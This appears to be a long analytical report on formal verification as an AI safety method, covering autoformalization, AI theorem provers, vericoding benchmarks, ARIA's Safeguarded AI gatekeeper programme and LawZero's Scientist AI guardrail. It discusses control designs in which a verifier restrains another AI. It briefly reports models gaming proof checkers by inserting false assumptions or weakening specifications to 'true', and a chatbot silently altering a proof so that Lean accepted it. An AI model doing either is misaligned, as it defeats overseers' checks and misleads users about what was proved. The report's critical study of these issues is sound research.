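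Suppose the informal statement is "the sum of two odd numbers is even". One candidate formal statement leaves out the condition that the numbers are odd, and the prover refutes it with 1 + 2. Another requires each number to be both odd and even. No such numbers exist, so this candidate is vacuously true, and a system that doesn't check for this would accept it.

Szegedy saw four ways for the loop to fail. The first translator might be too weak to start the loop. A weak filter might let mistranslations into the training data, so that each round made the translator worse. The translator might produce so many unprovable statements that progress stopped, or it might never generalize to a new branch of mathematics.

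He therefore proposed a less direct design. One neural network converts an image of a page into a vector (a list of numbers) that represents its meaning, and another converts formal statements into vectors of the same kind. The prover works forward from known theorems until it reaches a statement whose vector is close to the page's. Every statement it reaches this way is already proved, so a translation error does less damage. But two statements with similar vectors can mean different things, and the draft describes the filtering of candidates as one of the plan's weakest points.

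The draft predicted that machines would surpass humans in general reasoning within a decade. *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?* quotes the published paper as expecting that autoformalization could lead to a "human level mathematical reasoning engine" in the same period. The essay asks whether there is exactly one "human level".

The forecast for mathematics now looks good. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which Szegedy co-wrote, reported that a language model could translate 25.3 per cent of a set of competition problems perfectly. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (2026) described a large formalization that a researcher made quickly and cheaply with AI coding agents. In 2014 the same researcher had predicted that usable autoformalization was 25 years away. In July 2026 a mathematician used an Anthropic model to find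 a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, told Fortune (2026) that the result showed language models might eventually become the "supermathematician" that Szegedy had warned about.

Szegedy was less accurate in expecting machines to learn to reason through formalisation. Most of the recent results come from general-purpose language models, and formalisation often comes after the discovery.

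### Results in mathematics

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in Nature in 2025, comes closest to Szegedy's loop. A language model translated informal problems into millions of formal ones in Lean, and a prover trained on them by trial and error. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems after days of computation. People had translated the competition problems into Lean, so this result measures proving, not translation.

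*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Seed-Prover system proved 78.1 per cent of a set of formalised past olympiad problems. Together with a separate geometry engine, Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad.

The largest claims come from OpenAI, which is also the source of all the figures in this paragraph. In September 2026 the company announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations of fluid flow do not always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI says the solution took about 88 hours and formalising and verifying it took 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according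 to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* adds that an average result needed as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Independent checks have covered much less. OpenAI consulted a panel of mathematicians about the release, but the panel has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

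Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's paper on its Navier–Stokes proof with the Lean code and found that they contain different arguments. In one lemma, the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 because it uses a different infinite series. Another bound differs in its statement and proof. The Lean code therefore doesn't verify the written argument, though Bastounis and his co-authors accept that it shows the theorem is correct. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

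The same thing happens with much simpler mathematics. Bastounis and colleagues asked a chatbot to write in Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot used the correct factors without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted it would have concluded that the original proof was sound.

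A mismatch between two proofs doesn't harm a safety guarantee as long as one of them is valid, but it is dangerous if the theorem the machine proved differs from what people meant. Outsiders can't check for either mismatch without the files. In late October, OpenAI claimed a proof related to another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory in physics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding all 1,147 pages while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with them.

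### Results in software

Proofs about software are closer to what guaranteed-safe AI needs. Bursuc and colleagues tested "vericoding", in which a language model receives a formal specification and must write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. Their benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver supplies many of the proof steps, while in Lean the model has to direct more of the proof itself. These were the success rates in 2025:

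| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The figures in the paper's summary come from the right-hand column, but a user with only one model would have done noticeably worse. Lean's low rates may be partly due to training, since models had seen far more Lean mathematics than Lean software. On an older test that requires only proofs of existing Dafny programs, the best model's score rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent in 2025.

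The researchers work at the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so the figures don't depend on AI companies' claims. One of them, Max Tegmark, has an interest in favorable results because his proposal for provably compliant systems requires verification to take little effort. But the results are public, and others can repeat the tests.

Most of these tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. In 2026 researchers turned to larger proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Code, given whole lemmas and no special additions for proofs, outperformed specialised systems for Coq. *Vero* (2026) tests whether agents can write and verify collections of linked modules in Lean. The best configuration fully solved 27 of the 43 collections, and ten were solved by none. *Vero* attributes the failures to the difficulty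 of organising a large body of code, since the agents could handle individual proof steps.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about the kernel of xv6, a small operating system for teaching. Many copies of Claude Code worked on the proof in parallel, each with its own copy of a shared set of files, and Coq (now called Rocq) repeatedly checked the whole proof. The proof is 1.6 million lines long, eight times the length of the original seL4 proof.

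### Why feedback is fast

A proof checker rejects a faulty step within seconds and usually reports where the problem is. In the vericoding tests, the model received these error messages and tried again. On most tasks, it had five attempts. Developers can also use the checker's results for training. A model attempts many proofs, the checker marks each one, and the developers adjust the model to produce more proofs like those that passed. No human has to grade the proofs, so the amount of practice depends mainly on computing power. Bursuc and colleagues note that the start-up Harmonic used half a million processors to run Lean for its olympiad work.

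Large proofs take longer to check. The xv6 developers monitor checking times because every slow proof delays the next round of work. The wait is still far shorter than the 18 months between HACMS's red-team attacks.

A model that only has to satisfy a checker may find ways to cheat, so the checker's verdict is meaningful only if the model can't change what it has to prove. In the vericoding tests, models could insert a command that makes the checker assume something false, from which anything follows, or replace the required property with the word "true". Bursuc and colleagues wrote a script to catch such tricks and prevented the models from editing the specifications.

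### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Suppose an engineer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers and writes this specification: "for any two positions in the output, the earlier number is no larger than the later one". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no two positions to compare. The checker will correctly accept a proof that this program meets the specification.

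The engineer might add that the output must contain the same values as the input. This rules out the empty list, but for the input [3, 1, 3] the program may still return [1, 3], because both values appear. The specification must also require each value to appear equally often in the input and the output, which leaves [1, 3, 3] as the only acceptable answer. The program may still try every possible order until it finds a sorted one, and a list of only 20 different numbers has more than two billion billion orders. If speed matters, the specification must also limit how long the program can take.

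Experts miss such gaps too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". But it didn't require the result to include every shared element, so the empty list passes again. Automated tests found this gap, along with several labelling and copying errors that the reviewers had missed.

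The tests measure whether a specification is sound, meaning that it accepts the correct output for every test input, and how complete it is, meaning the share of altered outputs it rejects. For example, the input [3, 1, 3] has the correct output [1, 3, 3], and the altered outputs might be [3, 3, 1], [1, 3] and the empty list. All three versions of the sorting specification are sound on this test. The first rejects only [3, 3, 1], so its completeness is one third. The second also rejects the empty list and scores two thirds, and the third rejects all the altered outputs. These scores depend on which alterations the testers think of, and someone who knows what the program is for still has to supply the correct outputs.

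To measure how common faulty specifications are, Bursuc and colleagues read five successful solutions for each combination of language and task source, around 120 in total. About 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had poorly translated ones, so roughly a quarter of the accepted programs had a valid proof of something other than the intended property. The sample is small, and the figure isn't purely a machine error rate because people wrote some of the weak specifications. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may translate better. But even a much lower rate would be a serious problem for a safety guarantee, because the proofs don't show which specifications are wrong.

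### Does cheap proof remove the bottleneck?

In ordinary software, proofs that are easy to produce remove much of the work of checking specifications. A large program has thousands of internal specifications, one for each function, and a proof about the whole system exposes many of the wrong ones. Suppose the specification for a memory allocator guarantees that it returns an address but not that the address is free. Any function that needs free memory then can't be proved correct, so the proof of the main theorem fails. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* reports that the xv6 project relies on this effect to catch conflicts between parts of the kernel. People then mostly need to check the main theorem and its assumptions.

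When proofs take little effort to produce, they can also help people write specifications. An engineer can use the prover to check whether "the output is sorted" implies that the output is as long as the input, and the counterexample will show that the specification is missing a length requirement. *Vero* similarly uses machine-checked evidence against its own specifications to correct them.

Other tools, such as TiCoder, ask the user directly. TiCoder generates several programs from one request, finds an input for which they give different outputs, and asks which output is right. Lahiri reports that in a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they correctly evaluated rose from 40 to 84 per cent. 3DGen translated the written standards for 20 network formats into formal specifications and produced verified code from them. Both are promising, but network formats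 are unusually precise, and the TiCoder study used small benchmark problems.

People still have to supply the main theorem. Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right, and he lists concurrent software, changes to existing code and machine-learning systems among the cases that researchers don't yet know how to specify well. Slides from the Topos Institute (2026) list "Is the formalization the same?" first among four challenges for large-scale autoformalization. According to the same slides, people had checked and corrected the translations behind the advances of 2025. If AI systems write specifications faster than people can read them, this checking becomes the slowest step.

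Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in every case. They rank the problem as harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. These results concern the worst case, so they do not rule out a translator that is very good but imperfect. Similarly, no algorithm can solve the halting problem in general, but the seL4 team proved that its kernel never enters an infinite loop.

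Automated proof helps much less for a general AI system in the open world, because defining harm and modeling the world remain the hard parts. A prover can derive the consequences of a definition, which may show people that they dislike the definition, but it can't determine which definition they should use or test a world model against observations.

### Ratings for the narrow and the full goal

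The narrow goal rated here is an AI system that takes a formal specification approved by people and writes a program the size of an operating-system kernel and a proof that the program meets it. The full goal is to guarantee the safety of a general AI system with the same methods, including machine translation of human requirements into formal specifications.

Several groups could pursue these goals. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) lists Harmonic, Logical Intelligence, Axiom Math and Math, Inc. among the start-ups in AI mathematics, and DARPA has a program called Exponentiating Mathematics. In TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), Szegedy, then chief scientist at another start-up, Morph Labs, discussed formal reasoning as a way to make AI safer. OpenAI counts as the best placed here because of its resources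 and recent Lean proofs.

| Predictor | Narrow goal | Full goal | What would change a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-posedness | High: anyone can run the checker on the program and its proof | Low: "harm" has no agreed formal meaning | An agreed definition of harm would raise the full goal to medium |
| Maturity of formal methods | Medium: people have verified kernels in real use, but the AI-written kernel proof covers a teaching system | Low: nobody has proved such a property for a realistic system | An AI-verified kernel in real use would raise the narrow goal to high |
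| Feedback speed | High: checkers return verdicts in far less than weeks | Low: errors in the specification or world model may appear only after deployment | A way to find such errors within a year would raise the full goal to medium |
| Testable milestones | Medium: benchmarks such as *Vero* provide tests but no target dates | Low: no published steps lead from verified software to a general AI system | Two dated targets with outside tests, the first within two years, would raise either goal to high |
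| Funding | Medium: OpenAI can pay for years of work but has published no estimate of the cost | Low: OpenAI has announced no team or budget for this goal | A funded plan with a credible estimate would raise either goal |
| Leadership | Medium: OpenAI's managers can redirect the work but have not delivered verified software of this size | Low: no named person is responsible for joining the proofs to a specification and a world model | A leader with the authority to direct that work would raise the full goal to medium |

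The narrow goal rates one level higher than seL4 did at its start on feedback speed and milestones, and the same on the other four predictors.

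## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research funder ARIA, set out in 2024 to build an AI system that could run something like a power grid with a mathematical guarantee of safety. Such a guarantee requires a description of the world and a definition of what counts as safe, and the programme planned to use AI for much of that work as well as for writing proofs. ARIA backed it with £59 million and appointed David Dalrymple, first author of the paper that defined guaranteed-safe AI, to direct it. By autumn 2026, ARIA had cancelled the parts of the programme meant to train and deploy such systems and was offering £20 million for verified security software.

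### The gatekeeper workflow

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out the real-world consequences of another AI system's actions and keeps it within agreed limits. Suppose a grid operator wants AI to control a network of large batteries. The workflow would go like this:

1. The developers copy a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general AI models, and train each copy for a different job.
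2. One copy discusses risks and benefits with the people affected and turns their decisions into proposed changes to a formal safety specification.
3. Other copies question grid engineers, read scientific papers and analyse measurements, then propose changes to a world model of the grid.
4. People review every proposed change, as programmers review each other's code, and a version-control system records what they accept.
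5. The developers train another copy into a controller that both performs well and is easy to verify.
6. A further copy searches for a proof certificate. It must show that the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most p per cent for every starting condition in a set I, which may be infinite.
7. A small program, itself formally verified, checks the certificate. If the certificate is valid, the operator can deploy the controller. If not, the developers go back to training, often with an example of what went wrong.

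The AI systems that help write the specification and the world model are limited to roughly human ability, presumably so that people can follow what they propose. The controller and the proof search may be far more capable, because the check does not depend on their being trustworthy.

If a complete proof about a controller is too hard to find, the gatekeeper can check each action while the system runs. For example, before the batteries discharge, the verifier confirms that a simple backup controller could still very likely return the grid to a safe state afterwards. If the verifier can't confirm this in time, the backup takes over, since the previous check has already shown that it is very likely to succeed. This is an induction like the one for the water tank, except that each step is only very likely to succeed, so the risk adds up over time.

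### A limit on added harm

Dalrymple's thesis contains a sample specification. In slightly simplified notation, it reads:

P( for some person v: Harmed(v, AI acts, ω) and not Harmed(v, AI does nothing, ω) ) < 10⁻⁴

The symbol ω stands for everything the modellers don't know in advance, such as the weather and the demand for electricity. The world model runs each possible ω twice, once with and once without the AI controller. The specification requires that fewer than one in 10,000 cases involve harm to somebody who would have been unharmed without the controller.

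The formula does not count harm that the AI system prevents. Suppose blackouts would injure someone in one case in 100 if the AI did nothing. A controller prevents all of these injuries, but in two cases in 10,000 it injures an engineer who would otherwise have been safe. This makes injuries 50 times less likely, yet the controller fails. A controller that does nothing always passes, so the developers also need to specify what counts as success at the task.

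The number is meaningless until someone also specifies the period it covers and the definition of "Harmed". If the limit applies to a single day and the controller runs for a year, the chance of added harm could reach about 3.6 per cent. The thesis leaves the definition of "Harmed" to whoever builds the model. Dalrymple's revised *Safeguarded AI* (2024) uses "Injured" as its example instead, which is easier to define but leaves out other harms, such as losing money.

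The comparison also requires a causal world model, because it includes an outcome nobody can observe. Engineers can test the model's predictions about the grid as it runs, but they can only infer what would have happened on the same day without the AI system.

### Three doubts and a promised demonstration

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to answer a different sceptic:

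- **Scaffolding**, later renamed tooling, was for people who doubt that anyone can formally specify safety in the real world. Its answer would be a tool with which experts who are not mathematicians could build models and specifications of systems such as power grids or epidemics.
- **Machine learning** was for people who accept that such specifications are possible but think it would cost too much to train AI systems that provably meet them. Its answer would be a trained controller for an important complex system, tested in simulation, with proven safety bounds and better performance and resilience than uncertified controllers.
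- **Applications** was for people who think that nobody would use such systems because ordinary AI would win the market. Its answer would be an organisation that runs one in daily operation.

Dalrymple wanted a convincing proof of concept in at least one narrow domain by the end of the programme. AI would have to improve on the performance and robustness of existing operations, in a domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported the same promise when ARIA announced the programme that April.

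The demonstration was supposed to influence companies and governments far beyond its own domain. Dalrymple modelled their choice as a game between two players, each of which either develops AI without restrictions or uses powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. The safe option earns only a fraction r of the unrestricted profits for T years and full profits after that. At a yearly discount rate of 5.33 per cent, the share of the total value that the safe option keeps is

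α = γᵀ + r(1 − γᵀ), where γ = 1/1.0533.

Dalrymple assumed that people currently expect the safe route to take 30 years and to earn 3 per cent of the unrestricted profits in the meantime. The formula gives α as about 23 per cent, so neither player wants to cooperate. A successful programme would change these expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent, raising α to about 54 per cent. Each player would then prefer the safe route as long as it expected the other to take it too. The inputs are assumptions, but they explain why ARIA cared about a single power grid or supply chain, where success would mainly serve to persuade others that the safe route was feasible.

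### Applications chosen to be predictable

Dalrymple listed seven criteria for an early application:

- The problem comes in many sizes, from almost trivial to one whose solution would be a "game-changer".
- Scientists already understand the system in broad terms and can measure it in enough detail.
- Small differences in the starting conditions do not swamp the result.
- Unreliability is a serious barrier to using AI in the area.
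- The data are free of systemic bias, or the team has a plan to deal with it.
- Control at the largest scale would be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year.
- People already have some method, however costly or approximate, to compare with the new one.

The requirements for scientific understanding and predictability remove much of the difficulty of building a world model. Dalrymple wanted problems that are hard because they have many interacting parts, but where people understand how the parts behave. Electricity grids fit well because engineers know the physics, they measure the network constantly, and the difficulty lies in its size.

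This was a sensible way to choose a first demonstration, but it limited what the demonstration could prove. A verified grid controller would have shown that the method can handle large systems that people already understand. It would have been much weaker evidence that the method could handle an economy or an ecosystem, for which nobody has reliable equations, and weaker still for a general AI system acting in the open world, which fails both requirements. Some of Dalrymple's candidates also fit the requirements badly. For example, he listed weather prediction, although weather is a standard example of a system in which tiny initial differences grow.

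### From power grids to cybersecurity

The programme began to loosen its requirements before it cancelled anything. The revised thesis allowed the machine-learning area to use probability estimates that become exact only as computation grows without limit, if the method also searches for worst cases. On the verifier scale in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, this set the minimum at level 7, one level below what a strong guarantee requires.

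ARIA planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, to a single non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work. It funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, but cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before the proposals were due. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, reports that he told colleagues he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants, and that ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they could stop immediately. Dalrymple's reason was that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to produce would soon arrive anyway.

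Early in 2026, ARIA also dropped the second phase of applications in cyber-physical systems (machines and infrastructure that software controls). Under the tender for this area, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), two to four teams would have received "significant funding" to apply the programme's tools. ARIA explained on its programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The original plan relied on that hypothesis because a gatekeeper restrains only the AI systems placed behind it. If anyone can obtain an equally dangerous model without a gatekeeper, society also needs defences against that model.

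Around the same time, Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser and Nora Ammann succeeded him as director. She had helped run the programme as its technical specialist since before its launch. ARIA also had a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS at DARPA.

Ammann set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. It moved the £18 million to the tooling area, partly to speed up delivery, and gave the end of 2027 as the programme's closing date. Ammann repeated the argument about AI progress and added that international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. The programme now aims to build open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce verified software, hardware designs and models, starting with software that resists cyberattacks.

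The world model is much easier to build for cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for proposals, limits its claim to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work by sending data to a computer. It excludes attacks that rely on tricking staff, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical leaks such as a chip's power use. Within these limits, a proof can in principle rule out every attack, because the attacker can only choose the inputs. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would not prevent most of the cost.

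### Red-team attacks every eight weeks

The call offers £20 million. ARIA plans to fund three to six "Blue Teams", at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, to build and verify security software. A single independent Red Team, with £2 million to £3 million, will try to break into all of it. The work runs in eight-week sprints. A Blue Team spends six weeks building and proving, the Red Team attacks for a week, and in the final week the Blue Team studies the results and agrees its next target with ARIA.

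One suggested target is the control plane for networks built on WireGuard, a protocol that encrypts connections between devices. Companies use WireGuard to build private networks over the internet, and the control plane is the separate software that decides which devices may find and reach each other. A team would have to prove that only authorised devices can do so, and that this stays true whenever someone adds a device, changes a key or withdraws access. The property is therefore an inductive invariant, like the water level in the tank. The proof would assume that the encryption works and that whoever issues the devices' identities is honest. ARIA notes that researchers have already verified parts of the encryption protocol but not the control plane, where it sees most of the practical risk.

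Other suggested targets include the SSH software that administrators use to log in to servers, the computers that run AI models, and proof checkers. ARIA expects AI provers to find any flaw that lets an invalid proof through, so a verified checker would also protect other people's guarantees that rely on it.

The pace is ambitious. ARIA expects most teams to have two to four people, which gives a team at most 24 person-weeks of building and proving in each sprint. seL4's proof took 11 person-years, excluding work on tools. To verify something of that size in one sprint, a team would need AI to make the work about 24 times faster, though it may spread a large target over several sprints. ARIA allows for this dependence on AI by expecting teams to spend up to £200,000 per sprint on computing, which over seven sprints would take roughly half of a typical grant.

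HACMS's red team attacked only once every 18 months but had six weeks each time. ARIA's red team will have one week for each round and may have to attack five systems at once. It can study the Blue Teams' work while they build, and it is supposed to use AI too, but a week without a successful attack is weaker evidence of security than six weeks without one.

ARIA intended to choose the first teams by 31 July 2026 and start them on 1 September. In mid-November its funding page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, still stated that it would announce them "in the coming months". Projects may have started without an announcement. A second round of applications closed on 31 October, with decisions due on 30 November, though ARIA reserved the right to fund nobody. In early December ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* still listed the programme as open, and no announcement of awards from either round could be found.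 ARIA had planned from the start to keep accepting applications into 2027, so the second round does not imply that the first one failed. But the programme's end date is fixed, so a team that starts in January 2027 can complete only five sprints before the work ends that November.

### What the teams have produced

The theory teams have the most basic task, defining a language for world models. Engineers describe a power grid with differential equations, a computer network with discrete states and an epidemic with probabilities, but a safety proof may need all three. A lockdown changes both the course of an epidemic and the demand for electricity. The language also has to combine ordinary probabilities with Knightian uncertainty and include neural networks as components. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases.

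In August 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on theory listed 22 projects. Seven were marked "closed", but the page did not indicate whether they had finished or stopped early. The intended result is a single definition of the language, about as long as a dissertation. In May, Ammann still described this definition as a goal of the programme.

Individual papers have appeared, including one on Ammann's reading list about combining proofs of stability. It dates from April 2026 and is by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead a theory project. The method is to prove each part of a system stable, assuming its neighbours behave within certain limits, and then show that all the assumptions fit together. Such results matter for the programme because nobody could verify a national grid in one piece, but they are still some distance from a tool that a grid engineer could use.

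ARIA has also funded work to turn the theory into usable software. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a £14.2 million competition for the database, the proof checker and the interfaces people will use to work with AI agents. Ammann wants the database to accept a theorem only with its proof, and to let many agents work on separate copies at the same time. In May 2026, she presented these features as requirements, not as a finished product. Another ARIA competition offered £3.4 million for research on who should decide what counts as acceptable risk. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page for this area lists six funded teams from fields such as economics, law and philosophy.

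Among the application teams, ARIA highlights SAILS, which studies the supply of medicines. Its leaders, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses for safeguarded AI. They are now working with companies to build and test some of these applications. This is useful preparation, but ARIA does not report that the project has produced a controller with a safety guarantee. Existing application projects will run to their planned end, and a few may receive extensions.

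### The milestones of the two plans

| Promise | Deadline | Could outsiders see it fail? | State in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2024:** modelling tools for experts who are not mathematicians | End of programme | Partly: they could try the tools, but the plan set no standard | In progress |
| **2024:** a simulated controller with proven bounds that beats uncertified ones | None of its own | Yes | Dropped with the machine-learning area |
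| **2024:** a safeguarded system in daily use | None of its own | Yes | Dropped with the second phase of applications |
| **2024:** a proof of concept in a narrow domain worth billions of pounds | End of programme | Yes | Replaced by cybersecurity |
| **2024:** scientific consensus that the approach is viable | None | Hardly | Replaced by the aim of resilience |
| **2026:** an open-source toolkit for verified software and models | End of 2027 | Partly: they could see whether it exists, but the plan sets no target for speed or scale | In progress |
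| **2026:** verified security software that withstands the Red Team | Every eight weeks until November 2027 | Yes | No results announced |
| **2026:** adoption by real users | None | Partly: ARIA will judge whether a team has a credible route | No results announced |

ARIA has not met any of the 2024 promises. It dropped the ones that were easiest to test before anyone had attempted them, so the programme provides almost no evidence either way on whether a gatekeeper can work for a physical system.

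The new milestones are better in that outsiders can check them. In the 2024 plan, ARIA judged the theory work largely by how much the researchers had built on each other's results, and partly by "subjective review", which an outsider can't repeat. The 2026 call requires every team to publish its specifications and proofs, so anyone can rerun the checker. ARIA also plans an interim milestone after the first three sprints, which would fall in early 2027 if the work started on time. But the Blue Teams choose their targets with ARIA as they go. A team could pass every test by choosing easy targets, so the difficulty of the targets will matter as much as the number of successful attacks.

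### Active management or retreat?

There is a good case that ARIA managed its money well. It cancelled the £18 million award before spending it, and Dalrymple ended part of a plan he had designed himself, which few research leaders do willingly. He also had reason to expect help from elsewhere, since AI systems had become much better at writing proofs. ARPA-E's directors have similar powers, but the evidence from that agency does not show that using them leads to better research.

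However, better frontier models replace only some of the cancelled work. The revised thesis gave the machine-learning area four objectives: translate expert knowledge into formal models, reason consistently about those models, verify that actions are safe, and train controllers that can be certified. General-purpose models now help with translation and proof, but they do not necessarily produce certifiable controllers, because AI companies have little commercial reason to make their networks easy to verify. ARIA has also cancelled the physical applications that would have shown whether these abilities were developing.

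The new plan also sets lower goals for world models. Ammann hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, and may open another call for applications in 2027. For climate, epidemics and the economy, she suggests that verification may have to aim for "consistency" instead of "correctness". A consistent model doesn't contradict itself, but it can still be wrong about the world, in which case a controller that satisfies it may be unsafe.

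On balance, the changes look like both good management of a programme that ends in 2027 and a retreat from the hardest part of guaranteed-safe AI. ARIA is now more likely to deliver something useful, but its success would be weaker evidence about whether anyone can guarantee the behaviour of AI in the physical world. ARIA gave mostly strategic reasons for the changes, and did not report that the theory had failed or that grids had proved impossible to model. Its argument about openly available AI should still worry other supporters of gatekeepers, because even a perfect gatekeeper would not restrain a developer who chooses not to use one.

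### Ratings for the 2024 and 2026 goals

The 2024 goal rated here is the promised demonstration of an AI system that has a quantitative guarantee and improves on existing operations in one narrow domain. The ratings for this goal are judgements of the plan as it stood in 2024. The 2026 goal is security software that has machine-checked proofs and withstands the Red Team by November 2027.

| Predictor | 2024 goal | 2026 goal | What would change a rating |
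|---|---|---|---|
| Well-posedness | Low: the thesis left both "harmed" and the domain undefined | Medium: each team must state a formal specification, but the call leaves open which properties make the software secure | Fixed limits for one domain, such as a grid's frequency range, would have raised the 2024 goal to medium; an agreed list of properties would raise the 2026 goal to high |
| Maturity of formal methods | Medium: proofs existed for small or simplified physical systems | Medium: verified kernels and compilers are in real use, but some targets, such as the WireGuard control plane, have no verified equivalent | A verified network component of similar size in real use would raise the 2026 goal to high |
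| Feedback speed | Low: only real operation could fully test the world model | Medium: red-team results every eight weeks fall between "weeks" and "months", so the lower rating applies | Attacks every two or three weeks would raise the 2026 goal to high |
| Testable milestones | Medium: the simulated controller had a clear test but no date | High: the call sets dated rounds of proof and outside attack | Sprints without published results would lower the 2026 goal to medium |
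| Funding | Medium: £59 million would last for years, but the thesis wanted partners to share the cost of the machine-learning area | High: £20 million covers the planned teams until November 2027 | A fully funded machine-learning area would have raised the 2024 goal to high |
| Leadership | Medium: Dalrymple could redirect the work but had not delivered a comparable project | Medium: the same is true of Ammann | A director with a record like Fisher's on HACMS would raise either goal to high |

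The 2026 goal rates higher on four predictors and the same on maturity and leadership. Its profile resembles HACMS's, but with faster feedback and a published budget. The main new risk is the shorter schedule, because HACMS had four and a half years and ARIA's teams have at most 15 months.

Both goals are narrow. The full goal, a gatekeeper for general AI systems in the open world, now rates low on all six predictors. The first three ratings are low for the same reasons as for autoformalization's full goal. The last three are low because the 2026 plan contains no milestones that lead to the full goal, its funding runs out in just over a year, and nobody at ARIA is responsible for reaching the full goal. A successor programme with its own director, at least two years of funding and a published series of steps back towards physical systems would raise these three ratings to medium.

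## LawZero's Scientist AI

Scientist AI is Yoshua Bengio's proposal for an AI system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. It would learn many rival explanations of its data, estimate how probable each one is, and use them to predict what would happen if somebody took a certain action. Developers could use it as a guardrail that blocks another AI system's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI.

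ARIA's original plan had people review every change to the world model. Scientist AI would learn its world model from data, and nobody could check all of it, so safety depends on how well the system accounts for its own uncertainty. A 2024 theorem shows how an ideal version could account for it. LawZero has not yet shown that a trained version would come close enough to that ideal.

### Three theories about a reservoir

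Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derived a bound on the risk of an action for a system that does not know which theory of the world is true. A theory here is a world model that assigns a probability to everything the system might observe. Each theory τ starts with a prior weight P(τ). Once the data D arrive, Bayes' rule gives its posterior weight:

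P(τ | D) = P(τ) · P(D | τ) / (the sum of P(τ′) · P(D | τ′) over all theories τ′)

Suppose an AI agent that manages a town's water plans to reopen a disused reservoir. Three theories about the reservoir start with equal priors, and engineers then test water samples.

| Theory | Prior | Probability of the test results | Posterior weight | Probability of harm if the reservoir reopens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
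| The water is clean | 1/3 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| Algae grow in summer | 1/3 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 5% |
| The sediment is toxic | 1/3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 60% |

The posterior-weighted average probability of harm is 0.90 × 0.1 + 0.08 × 5 + 0.02 × 60, or about 1.7 per cent. If the town accepts risks of up to 2 per cent, a guardrail that uses this average lets the agent go ahead, even though the risk is 60 per cent if the sediment is toxic.

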